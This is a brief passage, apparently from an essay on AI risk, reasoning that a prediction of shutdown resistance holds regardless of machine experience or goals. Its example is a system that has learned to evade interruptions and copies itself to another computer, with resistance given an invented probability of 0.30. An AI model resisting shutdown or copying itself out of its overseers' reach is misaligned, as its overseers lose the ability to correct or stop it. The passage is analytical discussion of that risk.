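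The essay also holds that fears of a special kind make sense only if the system has experiences. The shutdown prediction doesn't depend on this, because a system that has learned to get past interruptions could copy itself to another computer whether or not it experiences anything. The prediction doesn't depend on the system having a goal component either. In the invented example, someone who became certain that the system had none would still have to give resistance a probability of 0.30, and would need separate evidence about the system's habits to lower that figure.
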